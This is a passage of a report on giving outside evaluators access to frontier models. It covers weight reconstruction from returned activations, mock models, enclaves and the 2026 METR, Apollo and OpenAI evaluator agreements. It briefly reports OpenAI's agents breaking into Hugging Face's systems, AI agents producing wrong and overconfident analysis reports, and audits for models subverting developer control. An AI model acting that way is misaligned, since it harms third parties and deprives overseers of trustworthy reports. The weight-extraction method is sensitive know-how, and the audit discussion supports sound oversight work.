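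Returning internal values can give away the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that a user may be able to reconstruct weights from activations together with the products of those activations and the weights. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of activations *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

y = Wx.

Suppose *W* has two rows and two columns. If the API shows that *x* = (1, 0) gives *y* = (3, 5), then the first column of *W* is (3, 5). If *x* = (1, 1) gives *y* = (4, 7), the two columns add up to (4, 7), so the second column is (1, 2). The user now has the whole matrix. In general, if the columns of *X* are independent input lists and the columns of *Y* are the matching outputs,

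W = YX⁻¹.

Solving for a matrix that takes 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 independent lists of input values. Each token provides one, so a text of about 3,000 words could be enough, though rounding errors would require more. A user who sees the gradients on both sides of the matrix can also solve for it, because the backward pass multiplies by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

An API that returned the final activations as well as token scores would especially expose the last layer, because a user could solve for it exactly. Carlini and colleagues could already recover it up to an unknown matrix from the scores alone.

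A provider can reduce the risk by returning activations only at points separated by nonlinear steps, so that no simple system of equations connects them. These activations would still be enough to compute a refusal direction or train a probe. The restriction doesn't prove that reconstructing the weights is impossible, and someone could also use the activations to help train an imitation of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which developers can object to a particular request and someone else settles the dispute. They consider making an API flexible, comprehensive and secure at once an unsolved problem.

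The amount of data is another problem. A fairly small model might have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, reading every layer once produces about 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 megabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Sending the experiment to the model and returning only the result is often more practical.

### Hosted experiments and mock models

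NNsight, an open-source Python library, works this way with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University. The researcher writes a short program, such as one that removes the refusal direction at layer 14 and then generates a reply. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF's servers, which carry them out while the model runs and return the values the researcher asked to keep. Researchers can read activations, change them and compute gradients. Many people can share one running copy of a model, so none of them needs the hardware to run it.

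NDIF hosts open-weight models, so it has no secret weights to protect. On a closed model, a researcher's program could return the weights one slice at a time. The provider could limit the results of each experiment to, say, 10 megabytes. Copying a model of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, would then take 156,000 experiments. But this wouldn't protect the model's design. To change the activations at layer 14, a researcher has to know that the model has a layer 14 and what its activations look like.

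The developer could also inspect each program before running it. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on them, and then submit the code to run on the real model and data. An auditor could write and debug code for latent adversarial training on the mock model. The developer would then check the code, run it on the real model and return only the attack success rates before and after training.

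In principle, this could support any white-box experiment. The weights stay with the developer, and the main leaks would come from the results and from whatever the mock model reveals about the real one's design. The main drawback is the time it takes. The auditor can use the mock model to check that the code runs, but not to find which settings will suit the real model, and latent adversarial training depends heavily on its settings. The auditor would probably have to submit the code many times, and the developer's staff would have to review every important change.

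### Secure enclaves and work on the premises

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps the data and programs inside it hidden even from the machine's owner. It can produce a signed record of which program it ran. A developer could load its model's weights into an enclave, and an evaluator could load secret test questions. Neither would see what the other had loaded, and both could use the signed record to check that the agreed program had run.

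That program determines what the evaluator could run, which might include a gradient attack or a round of training. The enclave protects the weights during the computation, but the output can still leak them if both sides approve a program that returns too much. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, have the same problem of scale.

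The alternative that needs the least new technology is for auditors to work in a secure room at the company, where they could have unrestricted white-box access, read the training code and try a new experiment as soon as the last one failed. Using the developer's own code would also save time, since finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

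Auditors who work on the premises can remember what they saw, even if they can't take the weights with them. An evaluator who works for several AI companies could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts, document review rooms and logs of every file opened. These precautions take up the time of the developer's staff, who may have little experience with them. Casper and colleagues argue that the extra risk is modest, because companies already trust employees with the same secrets, and competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

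### What the standards require

Europe's main text on outside access is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to spell out duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI. This can include access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards, where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and that the Code does not specify what these mean in practice.

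They propose three levels to fill the gap, and believe that each one matches one of the Code's three phrases:

| Level | Model access | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | best practice | minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | the state of the art | significant jumps in capability |
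| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | more innovative | step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

On this reading, a company could sometimes meet the Code's standard with black-box access alone. This is only Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. AL2 includes fine-tuning, so it would allow adversarial training on text, but full access to gradients requires AL3.

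Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate part of access, ranging from no testing before release to more than 20 working days. Time matters for robustness research because a good attack takes many rounds of revision. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with full white-box access, a week would leave little time to tune a method like latent adversarial training.

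Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but concentrate on security. Their report, which Google supported, draws on 39 experts and three workshops. They name seven kinds of risk: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate how severe each risk is for different kinds of access and assign precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. This could help a company that is willing to share gradients but doesn't know how to do so safely. Hurel and colleagues deliberately don't define how much access is sufficient, so their report wouldn't help an evaluator whose request the company had refused.

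Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead grade audits on four levels by how much confidence they can provide, and put the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An auditor with full access to one model can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company uses a different model internally or doesn't disclose an incident. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see records of how a company uses its computers and makes safety decisions, as well as the model's internals.

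### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Until autumn 2026, even well-connected evaluators mostly sent queries. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported receiving API access to the final model and to a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire, among other things. This is much more than a customer gets, but the model access is still black-box by Casper and colleagues' definitions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report.

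In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations that followed said that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication of the results. Both companies partly disputed this. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

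Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

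The ban on sharing architectural details is somewhat flexible. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR much as they would with a colleague, and that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also has to keep the work secret from staff who aren't involved in it, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

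These exclusions affect both kinds of audit in the dispute between O'Neil and Casper and colleagues. Without customer data, METR can't do what O'Neil would and directly check how Claude treated real users. METR may also find it hard to write new white-box experiments without knowing the architecture, since the researcher has to know which activations exist and how they connect. It could still use Anthropic's own tools, if the risk assessment teams have suitable ones.

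Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic chooses its evaluators, which limits their independence no matter what the contract allows. METR reduces one conflict of interest by refusing payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

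### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These include model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces much of the detail.

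Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will get relevant code and datasets, records of reinforcement learning (training in which rewards shape the model's behaviour), and permission to query checkpoints. They could compare checkpoints to find out when a behaviour first appeared and which rewards came before it, which they couldn't learn from the finished model alone.

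METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with a further assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour.

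| Agreement | Models and checkpoints | Training data | Activations | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | much the same internal systems as risk assessment staff | not specified | not specified | no veto, but narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | relevant checkpoints from one large run | transcripts from training and evaluation | not specified | can publish findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased | relevant data, with rewards and reasoning | not specified | two reports, with redactions |
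| Transluce at OpenAI | selected models, some unreleased | alignment tests and data on model behaviour | not specified | nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | training runs | not specified | yes, as part of analysing "model internals" | mainly reports to OpenAI, but also publishes findings |

Apollo has a right to publish, but its terms with OpenAI limit what it can include. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo found a problem but be unable to check the evidence.

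### What critics say is missing

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four evaluators good choices, but argues that the agreements fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and stay for a limited time. None of the four tasks covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can investigate. The article contrasts the agreements with METR's own standard from October, under which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

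Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, also see the agreements as a retreat from the September promise. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about its model architectures. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. They had warned colleagues that some new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. If they are right, evaluators may need the information that companies guard most closely to judge whether monitoring will keep working.

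A public dispute broke out within three weeks of the announcement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the full scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell who is right. But with evidence from only part of one run, Apollo would struggle to support a general claim about OpenAI's training. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

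More access wouldn't solve every problem. Earlier in the year, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An evaluator with a complete set of training records would face the same problem on a larger scale.

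### Gradients and adversarial training

None of these agreements is publicly known to include access to gradients or permission to do adversarial training. Goodfire's comes closest, because its researchers will analyse internals and help correct unwanted behaviour, but that work may need only activations. METR may be able to compute gradients at Anthropic if the company's risk assessment teams can. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power for independent tests, which could range from a large query budget to a full white-box setup.

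Adversarial training would also go beyond the tasks that OpenAI has given METR, Apollo and Transluce. Those groups look for model failures, or for gaps in the company's tests, and report them. OpenAI's staff then decide whether and how to retrain the model. An outside researcher with a new training method would still have to develop it on an open model and persuade the company to try it.
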